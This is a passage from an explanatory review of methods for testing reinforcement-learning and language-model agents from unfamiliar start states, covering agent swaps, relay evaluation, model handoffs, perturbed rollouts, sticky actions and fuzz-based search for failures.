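In an agent swap, another trained agent, rather than a person, produces the starting state. It plays from the usual start for n steps, and then the test agent takes over. Witty and colleagues named the method. They knew of no earlier work that used a second agent to test generalisation, although researchers already trained agents alongside other agents in multi-player games. The method needs no human recordings, so it also suits robot simulations that people can't easily control.

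On the grid, suppose the source agent plays "up, straight, down, straight", which wins. If the tester hands over after two moves, the piece is on (3, 4), where the steerer wins and the reciter loses. Now suppose the source agent plays "up, up, straight, straight" and the tester hands over after three moves. The piece is on (4, 5), from which nobody can win, so both test agents fail. A walking robot that is already toppling when the test agent takes over presents the same problem. If the tester takes states from any run, successful or not, the failure rate will include failures from hopeless positions as well as those caused by the test agent's weaknesses.

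### Relay evaluation, step by step

Lan and colleagues turned the swap into a procedure that removes most hopeless states beforehand. They call it relay evaluation, after the race in which one runner takes over from another. For one source agent and one test agent, it works like this:

1. The source agent plays M complete runs from the usual start.
2. The tester ranks the runs by return and keeps the best share, η.
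3. From each run that remains, the tester draws K states, none of them later than step T − L, where T is the length of the run.
4. The tester puts the test agent into each of these states and lets it play for up to L steps.
5. The test agent passes if it gets through all L steps and fails if the simulator ends the run earlier.

In the main experiment, M was 200, η was one half and K was 5, which gives 500 start states per source agent. A full run lasts 1,000 steps and L was 500, so every takeover happened in the first half of a run.

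Steps 2 and 3 are meant to supply controllable states. A state is controllable if at least one high-return trajectory, from any agent, passes through it at a step t ≤ T − L. The limit on t means that the agent that produced the trajectory played at least L more steps from the state, so surviving for the length of the test is possible. The definition sets no threshold for a "high" return, but in practice it means the better half of a well-trained agent's runs. Even the better half of a poorly trained agent's runs could be bad.

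The filter also discards some good test states. The run "up, up, straight, straight" earns nothing, so the tester drops all of it, including the square (3, 5). That square is controllable, because two moves down from it would win, but relay evaluation will include it only if a source agent happens to play "up, up, down, down".

### 160 agents on four robots

Lan and colleagues used four robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Humanoid has a torso, arms and two legs, Walker2d has two legs and moves in two dimensions, Hopper has one leg, and Ant has four. They left out a fifth, HalfCheetah, because its simulator keeps running after the robot falls over, so there is no standard way to define failure.

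For each robot, ten agents were trained with each of four methods. Soft actor-critic (SAC) rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied, which encourages exploration. Twin delayed DDPG (TD3) learns two value estimates and uses the lower one to avoid overestimating. The other two methods are PPO and a version of PPO trained to withstand falsified observations, called SA-PPO on Humanoid and ATLA-PPO on the other robots. Every agent served both as a test agent and as a source agent for the others with the same body.

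The table gives failure rates for source and test agents trained with the same method but in separate runs. Reference failure rates are in brackets.

| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO | SA-PPO or ATLA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38.0 ± 33.9% (0.92%) | 60.5 ± 30.1% (0.62%) | 81.6 ± 19.1% (3.91%) | 77.0 ± 26.4% (0.12%) |
| Walker2d | 26.9 ± 23.5% (0.78%) | 36.9 ± 28.1% (0.31%) | 70.1 ± 21.0% (0.00%) | 76.2 ± 20.0% (0.64%) |
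| Hopper | 32.6 ± 36.0% (0.37%) | 19.8 ± 22.1% (0.53%) | 56.5 ± 20.7% (0.85%) | 39.5 ± 31.6% (0.01%) |
| Ant | 2.70 ± 1.98% (0.63%) | 10.0 ± 11.6% (1.11%) | 3.52 ± 2.07% (1.03%) | 3.76 ± 3.57% (1.26%) |

On Humanoid, a PPO agent that takes over from another PPO agent falls about 80% of the time, compared with about 4% when the source agent continues from the same states. The two agents have the same body, task and training method, and differ only in the random numbers used in training.

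Lan and colleagues describe the 3.9% reference rate for PPO agents in two ways. In their abstract, they call it the failure rate "during regular testing", but in their results table, they define it as the rate at which the source agents fail when they continue from their own controllable states. The table's definition is the relevant one for a swap. The two rates differ for SAC agents on Humanoid, which fail 0.62% of the time from the usual start and 0.92% of the time when they continue from their own controllable states.

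A state was eligible only if the source agent had already survived 500 steps from it once. With a fully deterministic policy and simulator, the agent would survive every time, so reference failure rates above zero must come from some variation between the first run and the repeat.

The ± 33.9 around SAC's average failure rate of 38% must describe differences between agents or between pairs of agents, because the standard deviation across single states, each with a yes-or-no outcome, would be about 49 points. With a spread that wide, some SAC agents must have rarely failed after taking over, while others fell most of the time. The result of testing one SAC agent against one source agent therefore shouldn't be treated as typical of SAC. The failures of PPO agents on Humanoid are more uniform.

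SAC agents had the lowest failure rates in most comparisons. Some of their lead over PPO agents may come from longer training, since SAC and TD3 agents trained for three million steps and PPO agents for one million.

### When the falls happen

Most failures come soon after the takeover. On Humanoid, SAC agents failed on 38.0% of other SAC agents' states within 500 steps, 30.7% within 100 and 21.1% within 50. On states from SA-PPO agents, they failed on 83.8% within 500 steps and 73.8% within 50. A tester could therefore set L to 100 and find most of the failures in a fifth of the steps. The shorter test would also allow takeovers later in the run.

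Agents that don't fail after taking over generally score about as well as the agents they replaced. SAC agents that took over from other SAC agents without failing earned an average of 2,733 points over the next 500 steps, compared with 2,743 for the source agents from the same states.

Ending runs when the robot fell could have inflated the failure rates, since the agent might have recovered. To check this, Lan and colleagues let the Humanoid simulation continue after a fall and counted a run as a failure only if it earned less than 1,000 points in 500 steps, where about 2,800 is normal. SAC agents still failed on 32.3% of states from SAC runs and 82.8% of states from SA-PPO runs. Few of the fallen robots got up and earned a good score.

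### Faster source agents leave harder states

The failure rate also depends on which method trained the source agent. The next table shows how SAC agents did on states from each method, and how many points the source agents earned over the next 500 steps from those states.

| Robot | Source method | Source return, states SAC passed | Source return, states SAC failed | SAC failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
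| Humanoid | TD3 | 2,688 | 2,698 | 33.6% |
| Humanoid | SAC | 2,743 | 2,829 | 38.0% |
| Humanoid | PPO | 2,822 | 2,939 | 48.8% |
| Humanoid | SA-PPO | 3,288 | 3,428 | 83.8% |
| Walker2d | PPO | 2,504 | 2,558 | 14.5% |
| Walker2d | ATLA-PPO | 2,511 | 2,673 | 19.9% |
| Walker2d | TD3 | 2,974 | 3,118 | 22.7% |
| Walker2d | SAC | 2,979 | 3,139 | 26.9% |

On both robots, SAC agents fell more often after taking over from source agents that earned more reward. Within each row, the source agents also earned more reward from the states where SAC agents failed. The simplest explanation is that a fast robot is harder to take over, since robots that stay upright earn more reward by moving faster. Four methods per robot are too few to establish this, and the pattern is much weaker on Hopper, where all the source agents earned about the same reward.

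In another experiment that supports this conclusion, Lan and colleagues trained 40 SAC agents on Humanoid with randomly chosen settings, such as learning rate and network size, and used the best ten as source agents. They had hoped for a wider range of test states, but the states were easier. SAC agents failed on 16.6% of them, compared with 38.0% of the states from ordinary SAC agents. They suggest this was because some of the new source agents were worse runners, and therefore slower.

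Failure rates are hard to compare between studies because the same test agents may fail 17% of the time with one set of source agents and 38% with another. In Walker2d, SAC agents fell nearly twice as often from SAC states as from PPO states, so a source agent trained with the same method isn't necessarily the easiest to take over from.

### Why the body matters, and why training against noise doesn't help much

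Ant is the exception, with failure rates between 2.3% and 10.0% across every combination of methods. Lan and colleagues attribute this to its four legs, which make it hard to tip over. Humanoid has the most complicated body to balance and the highest failure rates. A test agent that makes a few poor moves after the handover can still recover on Ant but may fall within 50 steps on Humanoid.

A low failure rate on Ant is weaker evidence of generalisation than it looks, because the simulator ends an Ant run only when the body leaves its permitted range of heights or angles. An agent that stood still or walked in the wrong direction would pass. Testers would also need to measure the return after takeover to find out whether Ant agents resume the task. The permitted ranges differ between robots, so their failure rates are only roughly comparable.

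SA-PPO and ATLA-PPO train an agent to act well when an adversary slightly falsifies its observations. On Humanoid and Hopper, these agents handle a takeover somewhat better than ordinary PPO agents. For example, SA-PPO agents failed on 63.2% of the Humanoid states taken from PPO agents, compared with 81.6% for PPO agents. But on Walker2d, SA-PPO and ATLA-PPO agents did slightly worse than ordinary PPO agents on states from all four methods.

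A falsified observation only makes the robot appear to be off its usual path, so the agent does best to carry on as before. After a swap, the observations are accurate and the robot really is off that path, usually by much more than the small errors used in training, so carrying on as before is the wrong response.

### What an agent swap costs, and which states it misses

Training the source agents takes the most computing. Ten SAC agents need 30 million simulated steps, while collecting start states from 200 runs takes at most 200,000. Testing one agent from 500 states for up to 500 steps each takes up to 250,000 steps per source agent, or up to 9.75 million for the 39 other agents with the same body. That is more than three times as many steps as the agent's own training, though each step takes less computing because the agent isn't learning. Setting L to 100 would reduce the total to just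 under two million.

Many laboratories don't need to train separate source agents. Researchers usually train several copies of an agent with different random seeds to see how much the results vary, and these copies can act as source agents for one another. Training extra agents is harder to justify when an agent takes months to train and only one copy exists.

As with human starts, the start states may be ones the test agent would reach by itself, and Witty and colleagues warn against such overlap. For their swaps on Amidar, they chose five agents with different training or networks, hoping that the policies would differ enough. In the robot experiment, Lan and colleagues plotted states from six Humanoid agents on a two-dimensional map and found almost no overlap, even between agents trained with the same method. Such maps can exaggerate gaps, but the failure rates support the conclusion.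 SAC agents rarely fall from their own states, so states from which they fall 38% of the time can't mostly be their own. A low failure rate, as on Ant, could result from either good generalisation or overlap.

The start states are also clustered, like human starts from a single player, because each agent moves with much the same gait in every run. The PPO figure for Humanoid is based on up to 45,000 takeovers, but all the start states came from only ten agents, so a tester would learn more from adding source agents than from adding states per agent.

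Filtering for successful runs introduces its own bias. These runs contain few stumbles, so relay evaluation rarely tests whether an agent can rescue a robot that is in trouble but can still recover, which is when takeovers often happen in practice. The filter also favours the highest returns, so it may select the fastest runs, which seem to be the hardest to take over. It's unclear which effect is larger.

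*FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that failed runs contain many states worth testing. The researchers collected failed runs on kitchen and desk tasks from a model that controls a simulated robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. They marked the period in which each failure began and restored the exact simulator state from within that period. A human operator then took over and completed the task in 88.8% of attempts. The same person made all the attempts and could retry, and the researchers had screened the failures. Even so, most of these states were clearly recoverable, and a filter for successful runs would have discarded them all.

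Using a human to establish that a state is recoverable brings back the human work that agent swaps were meant to avoid. The takeovers took 14 hours of active control, and the annotation took another 5.4 hours. Li and colleagues also used the recordings to train the model to imitate the human recoveries. Its success rate from new failure states was then 29.4 percentage points higher than that of a copy with the same amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations. From the usual starts, however, its success rate was 30.0 points lower than the original model's. An agent can evidently get better at takeovers while getting worse at the ordinary task, so reporting only one of the two scores could badly mislead readers.

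### Swapping the player or swapping a team-mate

Agent swaps are easy to confuse with tests of cooperation, in which a researcher pairs an agent with a partner from a different training run to see whether it can work with unfamiliar partners. In a kitchen game, for example, one agent might chop while the other serves. The test agent controls the same cook for the whole game, and its partner also stays until the end.

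For the test agent, the partner is part of the environment, so a new partner changes the transition function, and the same action in the same state now leads to different results. In an agent swap, the transition function stays the same, and the source agent affects what happens after the handover only through the state it leaves behind. A poor result in the kitchen may be due to the partner. But if a robot falls after a swap, and the source agent would have stayed up from the same state, the fall is due to the test agent.

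Lan and colleagues also distinguish their test from hierarchical reinforcement learning, where several agents take turns at parts of one task. Those agents train together, so each has practised starting from the states where the others stop.

### Language models that continue another model's work

Some coding tools let a user change models partway through a task, for instance when a cheap model gets stuck. The new model then has to continue work that another model began. Several tests since 2025 have deliberately put language-model agents in this position.

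Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a test that selects runs in the opposite way to relay evaluation. Letta, which builds such agents, had a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, attempt tasks in a computer terminal and kept only the failed runs. Five stronger models then started from what it had left behind. They averaged 26.3% on the original tasks and 11.2% on these recovery tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet fell from first on the original tasks, with 34.8%, to third in recovery, while GPT-5 came first in recovery but scored 20.2% on the original tasks.

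The drop in the average is hard to interpret because tasks that a weak model fails are probably harder than average, and the post gives no fresh-start scores for those tasks alone. The test also had no equivalent of the controllability filter, so some terminals may have been impossible to recover. The change in ranking is better evidence, because all five models took over the same terminals.

Letta also varied what the new model received. Performance was lower even when the model got only the terminal as the failed run had left it, fell further when it also got a summary of the earlier actions, and was lowest with the full list of actions. Robot swaps involve no such choice, because the simulator state contains everything that affects what happens next and a test agent without memory needs nothing else. A language model works from both the environment (files, programs, accounts) and a text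 record of what has happened so far. The record contains the earlier model's guesses, arguments and mistakes, and the new model may keep reasoning from them as if they were its own. The record resembles the hidden state of a recurrent network filled by another agent's play, except that the tester can read, shorten or omit it.

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) used this to separate the effect of the text from that of the files. The tasks were 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, which uses automated tests to check whether a repair works. Each pairing had a cheap and a strong model from the same company: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. One model began, and the other took over at one of seven points, set between the 5th and the 50th percentile of the first model's usual run length on tasks of similar difficulty. The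 edited files always stayed in place, and the new model received either the full history, a summary or no history. The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over the seven points.

| | Strong takes over (Claude) | Strong takes over (GPT) | Cheap takes over (Claude) | Cheap takes over (GPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 60.7% | 58.7% | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Strong model alone | 79.2% | 83.7% | 75.8% | 85.8% |
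| Takeover with full history | 69.2% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Takeover with first model's summary | 71.8% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 79.8% |
| Takeover with files only | 72.4% | 79.7% | 60.9% | 75.4% |

The baselines differ between columns because each column includes only tasks on which the first model was still working at the point of takeover.

A strong model that takes over from a cheap one with the full history solves more tasks than the cheap model would have alone, but far fewer than the strong model would have from the beginning. For the GPT pair, the loss is 16.2 points. Removing the history recovers 12.2 of them, and the inherited files account for the other four or so. For the Claude pair, the loss is 10.0 points, about three from the history and seven from the files. Ganz and colleagues ran each task once per condition, but the gain from removing the history is clear in both families,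 with 95% confidence intervals of 1.3 to 5.0 points for Claude and 9.2 to 15.4 for GPT.

When the cheap model takes over from the strong one, it solves more with the strong model's history than without it. The cheap Claude model solves 65.6% with the history and 60.9% without it, and the cheap GPT model solves 81.0% with it and 75.4% without it. The history helps because it contains better reasoning than the cheap model would have produced itself.

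These results are much milder than the falls on Humanoid. There, the test agents did far worse than the source agents would have done from the same states. The strong language models did better than the source model, though not as well as they usually do. Mistakes are also easier to recover from in a coding task than when balancing a robot, because the new model can stop, reread the files and undo a bad edit.

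In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) found that the full history helped every model they tested. They interrupted a Qwen model at 181 points in 75 tasks from the same collection and had three models of roughly similar size continue. These models solved 46.4%, 42.5% and 34.3% of the cases when given only the files, and 52.5%, 49.2% and 49.2% when given the full history. The history also cut the median number of actions and observations by more than half, since the new model didn't have to rediscover what the first had tried.

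The two results are compatible if a history's value depends on how capable its author is compared with the model that takes over. KC and Budathoki used models that did not differ greatly in ability. They also labelled the history as another agent's work and told the new model to check it, while Ganz and colleagues passed the history on without comment. The label alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the strong Claude model's score rose only from 69.3% to 70.5% when Ganz and colleagues added a notice that a different model had done the earlier work.

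The solved rates in *Handoff Debt* also show why a tester should check what work remains at the takeover. In 61 of the 181 cases, the Qwen model had already solved the problem, and the next model only had to avoid breaking the solution. In the 110 cases that still needed work, the three models solved between 13.6% and 23.6% with files only, much less than their overall rates.

*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) studies conversations in which a second model writes only the last turn. It tests every model taking over from every other and summarises the results with two numbers per model, one for its effect on successors and one for its sensitivity to what it inherits. On one set of tasks, the switch changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 points, and the two numbers accounted for about 70% of the variation. The same analysis could be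 applied to the robot results, where all agents have difficulty taking over from SA-PPO on Humanoid.

When a language model takes over a task, the files and text may lack a usable record of earlier actions and decisions that it has to respect. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Restart*, give the example of an agent that has to pay an invoice and send the receipt. The first model has paid but not sent the receipt. If the second model starts again, it pays twice, and if it assumes the job is finished, the receipt never goes out. Even with the full transcript, it may overlook the unsent receipt or reconsider a choice of invoice that the user has already confirmed. A tester can run such a takeover repeatedly on a simulated payment system, but not on a real one, because nobody can restore the state from before the payment.

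## How do perturbed rollouts work, and how far off the path do they lead?

In a perturbed rollout, the test agent supplies its own start states, so the method needs neither a person nor a second trained agent. Witty and colleagues call their version k-OPA, short for "k off-policy actions".

### The k-OPA procedure

1. The test agent plays n steps from the usual start.
2. For the next k steps, the tester replaces its choices with random actions.
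3. If the episode has ended by then, the tester discards the run.
4. Otherwise the agent takes back control and plays on.
5. The tester scores only what happens after the agent takes back control.

Witty and colleagues tested this on Amidar with k set to 10 and 20, and n set to every multiple of 100 from 100 to 900. They warn that the episode may end before the k actions are complete. Discarding such runs is the simplest solution, but it has a drawback.

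If both the game and the agent are deterministic, the first n steps always lead to the same state, so nine values of n give only nine states from which the random actions can begin. All other variety comes from the random actions. Amidar has five movement actions, so ten random steps allow 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, different sequences, compared with 31 no-op starts. Many of these sequences end in the same state, so there are far fewer distinct start states.

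Perturbed rollouts also avoid most of the memory problems of an agent swap. When the agent takes back control, its stored frames or hidden state come from its own run, apart from the last k steps.

### How far random actions lead

Suppose the agent stands on a long line of cells, and each random action moves it one cell left or right with equal probability. After ten actions, it is ten cells from its starting cell in only 2 of the 1,024 possible sequences, because steps in opposite directions cancel.

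The displacement is a sum of k steps, each +1 or −1. Squaring the sum gives k, because each step squared is 1, plus products of different steps, which average zero. The average squared displacement is therefore k. The typical displacement is the square root of k, so doubling it takes four times as many random actions. It is 3.2 cells for k = 10 and 4.5 for k = 20.

The agent ends on the cell where the random steps began if exactly half of them go left. For k = 10, this happens in 252 of 1,024 sequences, or 25%. The last column of the table assumes that each random action also has a 3% chance of ending the episode.

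| Random actions (k) | Typical displacement | Ends on the cell it left | Ends within two cells | Runs that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 cells | 25% | 66% | 74% |
| 20 | 4.5 cells | 18% | 50% | 54% |
| 40 | 6.3 cells | 13% | 36% | 30% |

An odd k would prevent exact returns, but it wouldn't help much. With k = 11, 45% of runs end one cell away.

Whether such a return spoils the test depends on whether anything else in the game moves. If nothing does, the agent is back in an on-policy state, and a quarter of the tests with k = 10 repeat the ordinary evaluation from that point. In Amidar the enemies keep moving, so the agent is in a familiar place ten steps late. This new state differs only in timing, much as if the tester had inserted idle steps mid-game.

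A start state some distance away can also still be on the agent's usual route. If that route runs along the line, the agent already visits the cells on both sides, and only moves across the route lead off it. Witty and colleagues ask testers to avoid such overlap. Testers can check for it by recording undisturbed runs and comparing each start state with the states in them.

A tester can move the agent further in the same number of steps by holding each random action for longer. On the line, four random choices held for five steps each give a typical displacement of 5 × √4 = 10 cells, more than twice that of twenty independent choices. Witty and colleagues allow for such variants, in which the k actions are chosen by some rule other than uniform random sampling.

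### What discarding runs does to the sample

With a 3% risk per action, 0.97¹⁰ or 74% of runs survive ten random actions, and 0.97²⁰ or 54% survive twenty. Discarding the runs that don't survive leaves the tester with fewer runs and removes more of the dangerous places than the safe ones, because the risk is higher on a narrow ledge than in an open field.

Suppose half of the points of departure are completely safe, while at the other half each random action has a 6% risk of ending the episode. The average risk is still 3%. After ten random actions, all the runs from safe points survive, but only 54% of those from dangerous points do. Runs from dangerous points therefore fall from half of the sample to 35% of the surviving runs, and after twenty actions to 22%. A larger k thus leads further from the path but also towards safer parts of the environment, so an agent could appear to get better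 as k increases.

The discard rule also keeps some start states that it should remove. On the five-by-five grid, three random moves from the usual start put the piece on (4, 1) or (4, 5) in more than a quarter of runs. No agent can win from either square, but these runs still count because the episode has not ended. Unlike an agent swap, k-OPA has no reference failure rate, so its failure rate combines the agent's mistakes with failures that no agent could have avoided. A tester could have several other agents continue from the same states and exclude the states from which none succeeds, but this might also remove states that are hard but winnable.

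### Choosing k and n

No value of k suits every environment, because the same number of actions can disturb some environments much more than others. On Atari, where an action commonly lasts four frames, ten random actions take two-thirds of a second. The tester can run a short pilot to measure how far the random actions move the agent and how many runs survive at each n. If nearly all runs end close to where they began, k is too small. If survival varies widely between values of n, the average will mostly reflect the safe ones, so the tester should report each n separately, along with the number of discarded runs.

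Witty and colleagues used two values of k, which can show whether performance gets worse with distance, but only if a similar share of rollouts survives at both values. Otherwise, a difference between the two averages could also reflect which rollouts survived.

The values of n should cover the agent's whole usual run. An agent that normally loses by step 600 supplies few start states at step 700, and those few come from its luckier runs. Comparing agents is also harder because each one starts near its own path. A weak agent that never leaves the first room is tested only in that room, while a stronger one also has to cope with the next. To compare them fairly, the tester can pool the start states and test both agents from all of them, which adds an agent swap to the test.

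### One burst or noise throughout

k-OPA disturbs the agent once and then leaves it alone. Other tests disturb it throughout the episode. Machado and colleagues compared several of these with no-op starts and human starts when they were choosing a standard for Atari. Their objection to human starts, that the game stays deterministic after the takeover, applies to k-OPA as well.

The simplest continuous disturbance is random action noise, which gives each of the agent's actions a small chance of being replaced by a random one. DQN and similar agents explore in the same way during training, so they have already practised under noise at the training rate. Machado and colleagues object that this noise can badly disrupt a sound policy. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, the player can lose a life through one wrong action near the edge.

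Random frame skips vary how long each action lasts, for example three, four or five frames, without changing which action the agent chooses. The agent can't react until the period is over, but its actions still take effect at once, so it has perfect reaction time. Because the periods differ in length, the discounting of later rewards also becomes random.

Machado and colleagues prefer sticky actions. At each frame the game executes

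the agent's new action, with probability 1 − ς,

the previously executed action, with probability ς,

where ς, the stickiness, is normally 0.25. A new action then takes effect immediately 75% of the time, one frame late 19% of the time and two frames late 5% of the time. The average delay is ς / (1 − ς), or a third of a frame, which is about six thousandths of a second. The agent can also change its mind during the delay. A Q\*bert player heading for the edge can switch to "do nothing" before landing, and the game will probably not carry the earlier action on for long enough to push it off.

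These small delays are enough to ruin a memorised sequence. If a sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. An agent that responds to the screen can correct for each delay, but errors build up if it only replays memorised moves.

Continuous noise rarely takes a good agent far from its path, because the agent keeps correcting. Suppose the agent on the line always steps back towards its own cell, and the tester replaces 5% of its actions with random ones. The probability that it leaves its cell and gets three cells away in three consecutive steps is 0.05 × 0.025 × 0.025, or about 1 in 32,000, because the first random action can go either way but the next two must go in the same direction as the first. A burst of ten random actions leaves it at least four cells away in 34% of runs. Continuous noise therefore tests whether an agent can handle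 frequent small errors, and a burst tests whether it can recover from one larger error.

### What happened to a memorising agent

Machado and colleagues tested sticky actions on the Brute, their algorithm that stores histories of play and repeats the best one. They compared it with DQN and with Sarsa(λ), an older learning method that here used hand-designed descriptions of the screen. Each trained for 50 million frames, once in the deterministic game and once with a stickiness of 0.25.

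| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | Sarsa(λ), deterministic | Sarsa(λ), sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

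The Brute lost between 62% and 96% of its score in the four games where its score without the noise was high enough for a percentage to be meaningful. DQN lost 11% in Asterix and at most 3% elsewhere. Sarsa(λ) lost between 10% and 19% in every game except Freeway, so the noise can lower a learning agent's score too.

This shows that memorisation is a poor way to *learn* a sticky game. Each algorithm was scored under the same conditions it learned in, so the comparison doesn't measure how an agent trained in a deterministic game copes with noise added afterwards, which is the relevant question for a test of finished agents. Salimans and Chen's Montezuma's Revenge agent faced that change and lost most of its score under sticky actions. Machado and colleagues also reproduce results from Hausknecht and Stone, who compared two versions of an evolved neural network over 61 games. The version that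 had memorised its play did much worse under several kinds of mild noise. The version trained with some noise did worse in the deterministic games but kept more of its performance when they became noisy.

The standard rules for Atari that followed put the noise into training as well as testing. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under Machado and colleagues' recommendations, its median score fell from 4.20% of the human world record to 2.61%. The fall can't be attributed to the noise (sticky actions) alone, because they also gave the agent all 18 joystick actions and stopped ending training episodes when it lost a life.

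No-op starts change much less. Giacobbe and Kroening checked seven agents against 43 safety rules, such as not losing a life, from 30 no-op starts per game. In most of the 301 agent-rule combinations, the agent either kept the rule in all 30 runs or broke it in all 30. They conclude that their rules are insensitive to this noise. This also suggests that 30 no-op starts give little information beyond the first few.

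The default kind of noise differs between software packages. Giacobbe and Kroening wrote in 2021 that the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard Atari software, used sticky actions, while OpenAI's Gym, a popular package built on it, used random frame skips. An Atari score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the kind of noise, its probability and whether the agent trained with it.

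### Why the method is cheap, and why it stays near the path

k-OPA needs only the environment and the agent to produce start states. If the simulator can save its state, one run of 900 steps provides all nine departure points. Taking ten different sequences of ten random actions from each would give up to 90 start states in 1,800 steps total, whereas training the ten SAC source agents in Lan and colleagues' robot experiment took 30 million steps. The method works in any simulator that allows random actions, including those that people can't control. Random actions are harder to justify on a real car or a live payment system.

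k-OPA takes little effort because it creates each start state by taking a few random steps from somewhere the agent already goes, but this also keeps the tests close to the agent's usual path. If the agent never reaches the second level of a game, k-OPA will hardly ever test it there, while one human recording might. This suits a tester who wants to know what a small slip would lead to, but it is a serious gap for one who wants to know whether the agent can play the whole game.

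Agents may also recover easily from small slips. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) tested a driving agent that had won a competition in CARLA, a driving simulator. In 1,000 ten-second runs of 100 decisions each, the test forced the steering fully left or right at random moments. With one forced decision, the agent never crashed. With 5, 10, 25 and 50 forced decisions, it crashed in 1.5%, 2.3%, 6.0% and 11.5% of runs.

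Pang and colleagues conclude that well-trained agents quickly recover from inconsistent actions. Their result is good evidence that agents recover from isolated errors, but weaker evidence that they recover from larger ones, because left and right turns partly cancel, as on the line, and the agent had control between the forced turns. If the agent crashed during a forced turn, the turn itself may also have caused the crash. Forcing the same number of turns in one burst, and counting only crashes after the agent regained control, would have shown more clearly how well it recovers.

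### Searching for bad states

If random disturbances rarely cause failure, a tester can search for the ones that do. Much of this work comes from software testing, where "fuzzing" means feeding a program many altered inputs and keeping the promising ones to alter again.

MDPFuzz, by Pang and colleagues, applies fuzz testing to agents. It starts with randomly sampled initial states and estimates how sensitive the agent is at each one by altering the state slightly and dividing the change in total reward by the size of the alteration. The program then repeatedly picks a state, favouring sensitive ones, alters it slightly and runs the agent. If the agent crashes, the program records the altered state. Otherwise, it keeps that state for further alteration if the reward fell or the run differed from earlier ones. It measures how new a run is by fitting a statistical model to the earlier runs and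 calculating how probable the new one is under that model.

In twelve hours, the search found an average of 162 crashes for the CARLA agent, from about 3,480 altered starts. Two hours of random sampling beforehand had found one crash. On a system for avoiding collisions between aircraft, the search found 136 crashes, but needed about 161,500 altered starts.

The program rearranges the initial scene, for example by moving 100 vehicles, so these tests are not perturbed rollouts in the strict sense. The new arrangement may not be reachable from the usual start. Pang and colleagues leave later states alone because changing the scene mid-run could make it unrealistic. A burst of random actions avoids that problem because every step follows the simulator's rules.

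Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, confirmed part of the result. They rewrote the program and compared it with purely random testing on seven tasks, with 5,000 tests per method, and fuzzing found more failures in six. *MDPFuzz* had reported that its check for new behaviour helped, but in the replication a version without the check always found at least as many failures as the full one, with 33% more in CARLA and 175% more in the aircraft task. The check also more than doubled the running time in most tasks. The replication concluded that the check wasn't needed, but some later work still describes it as helpful. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) cites the replication and calls the check effective but slow. Mazouni and Gotlieb also found serious bugs in the original code, one of which stored the final state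 of a run where the initial state belonged.

The seventh task was Lunar Lander, where the agent must land a spacecraft and fails from about 0.5% of starts. Random testing should find about 25 failures in 5,000 tests at that rate, and the fuzzers did no better. Mazouni and Gotlieb then mapped four million starts and found that the failures were clustered, which should help a search find them, but they couldn't explain why it hadn't helped the fuzzers.

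The number of failures a search finds doesn't measure an agent's failure rate. MDPFuzz's 162 crashes in 3,480 altered starts come to 4.7%, but the program chose those starts because they were close to a crash. Many of the crashes may also be variations of one fault. In CARLA, Mazouni and Gotlieb found signs that the fuzzers concentrated on certain clusters while random testing found more widely scattered failures. Random disturbances are therefore better for estimating how often an agent fails, and a search is better for finding examples to study or repair.

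### Searching near the edge of danger

In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Tappler, Cano and colleagues tested agents that play Super Mario Bros. Their program first searches for any sequence of actions that completes the level, backing up whenever Mario dies. If it backs up to a point on the route that eventually succeeds, that point is a "boundary state", where one choice leads to certain death and another to the goal. The program then replays the route up to each boundary state, so every start state is reachable, and lets the agent play 40 steps from there.

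The agent with the largest choice of actions died in about 38% of these tests, and the one that could only run and jump to the right died in 10%. Every test was survivable, since the successful route continues from each boundary state. The comparison may slightly favor the second agent, because the search also used only running and jumping to the right, so its route was probably closer to that agent's usual play.

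A further set of tests is an exhaustive form of k-OPA. The program stops k steps before a boundary state and tries every possible sequence of k actions, returning control to the agent after each one. With five actions and k = 2, there are 25 tests per boundary state. These tests cover every short deviation at the most dangerous moments, whereas random bursts would mostly fall in safe places. But the number of tests grows exponentially with k, and some sequences may lead to certain death, so there is no guarantee that the agent could have survived a test it fails.

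Tappler and colleagues also test performance more broadly. They alter the successful route many times, keep versions that score well or visit new states, and let the agent take over partway through them. They then compare the agent's score with the altered route's own score, much as a relay evaluation compares it with the source agent's. At early takeover points, only the well-trained agent that runs and jumps to the right beat the route's score. The search took minutes and the alterations a few hours on a laptop, while training took several days on a computing cluster.

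The method depends on finding a successful route first, which may be as hard as training the agent. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) adds that a single route may not pass near every danger in a complex environment. Newer methods try to predict where failures will occur. According to *FairTest* (2026), INDAGO learns from the situations in which the agent failed during training and finds 50% more failures than earlier methods, while PRT takes half the effort of random testing to find a failure. INDAGO needs training records, which an outside evaluator may not have.

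### Robot arms that start in a different pose

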